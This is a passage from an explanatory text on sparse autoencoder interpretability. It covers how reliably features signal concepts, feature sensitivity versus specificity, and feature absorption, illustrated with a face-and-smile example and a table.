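If all the concepts are equally common, a feature with the average score in the last column removes between 20 and 50 per cent of the uncertainty about the concept. That is much better than an ordinary neuron but far from certainty. The averages may also be too high, because Fereidouni and colleagues gave a perfect score to any feature whose activations all came from one concept, and a rarely active feature can meet this condition by chance. The score also depends on labels from outside the model, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out, so it can't detect a mixture of concepts that nobody has labelled.

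Even some features had activations that overlapped almost completely for different kinds of news. Taking activation strength into account helped the researchers remove a concept from the model. When they reduced each activation by the probability of the unwanted concept, working on features removed the concept more precisely than working on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set whole features or neurons to 0, features did better in only 19 of 40. The graded values therefore contained usable information about which concept was present, although an observer had to supply the labels to extract it.

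### When a feature is silent

A probability of 0 would mean that the concept is certainly absent, but a feature's activation can be 0 for many other reasons, such as the sparsity penalty, which removed the clock and the cactus in the pentagon example.

In their July 2024 update, Olah's colleagues at Anthropic distinguished specificity, the probability that a concept is present when its feature is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. They had a language model rate how relevant three concepts were to each of 160,000 short passages, and found that the corresponding features from *Scaling Monosemanticity* were mostly inactive throughout the most relevant passages. The "popular tourist attractions" feature was inactive throughout a passage about the temple of Angkor Wat, and the "brain sciences" feature did not activate on a technical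 description of how nerve fibres grow.

Other features often respond where the expected one doesn't. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature didn't respond to the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", but a different Arabic feature responded in exactly those places. In the July study, a feature for the history of tourist attractions responded in every highly relevant passage about such attractions. Someone who checks only one feature can therefore conclude that a concept is absent when another feature represents it. Anthropic's researchers couldn't explain all the gaps this way.

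Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on text similar to passages that activate them. Their method doesn't rely on a written description of each feature, which might be wrong. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the feature. In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

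That is only about 6 per cent of the interpretable features, so most passed. But Tian and colleagues had excluded features that were rarely active or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the original 10,000, which may be simpler than average. People compared the passages that failed to activate a feature with ones that had activated it, and rated 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable. The rate for passages that did activate the feature was close, at 83 per cent. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders got larger, so adding features didn't solve the problem.

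One cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature represents some instances of a general concept in place of the general feature. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a smiling face contains a "face" direction and a "smile" direction, each at strength 1 and at right angles. With a separate feature for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If the smile feature's direction also includes the face direction, that feature can reconstruct both on its own. The combined direction has a length of 1.41, so the penalty falls to 1.41, and the general face feature stays at 0.

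*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a general version of this result. For a general concept and a specific one that never occurs without it, the reconstruction can remain perfect at every degree of absorption, while the penalty keeps falling as absorption increases. Absorption can therefore also be partial:

| Share of the face direction absorbed | Face feature, neutral face | Face feature, smiling face | Smile feature, smiling face | Total penalty for the smiling face |
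|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Half | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| All | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the middle row, the face feature drops from 1 to 0.5 when the person smiles because another feature supplies the rest of the face direction. Both pictures certainly contain a face, and the smile doesn't make it smaller or less visible.
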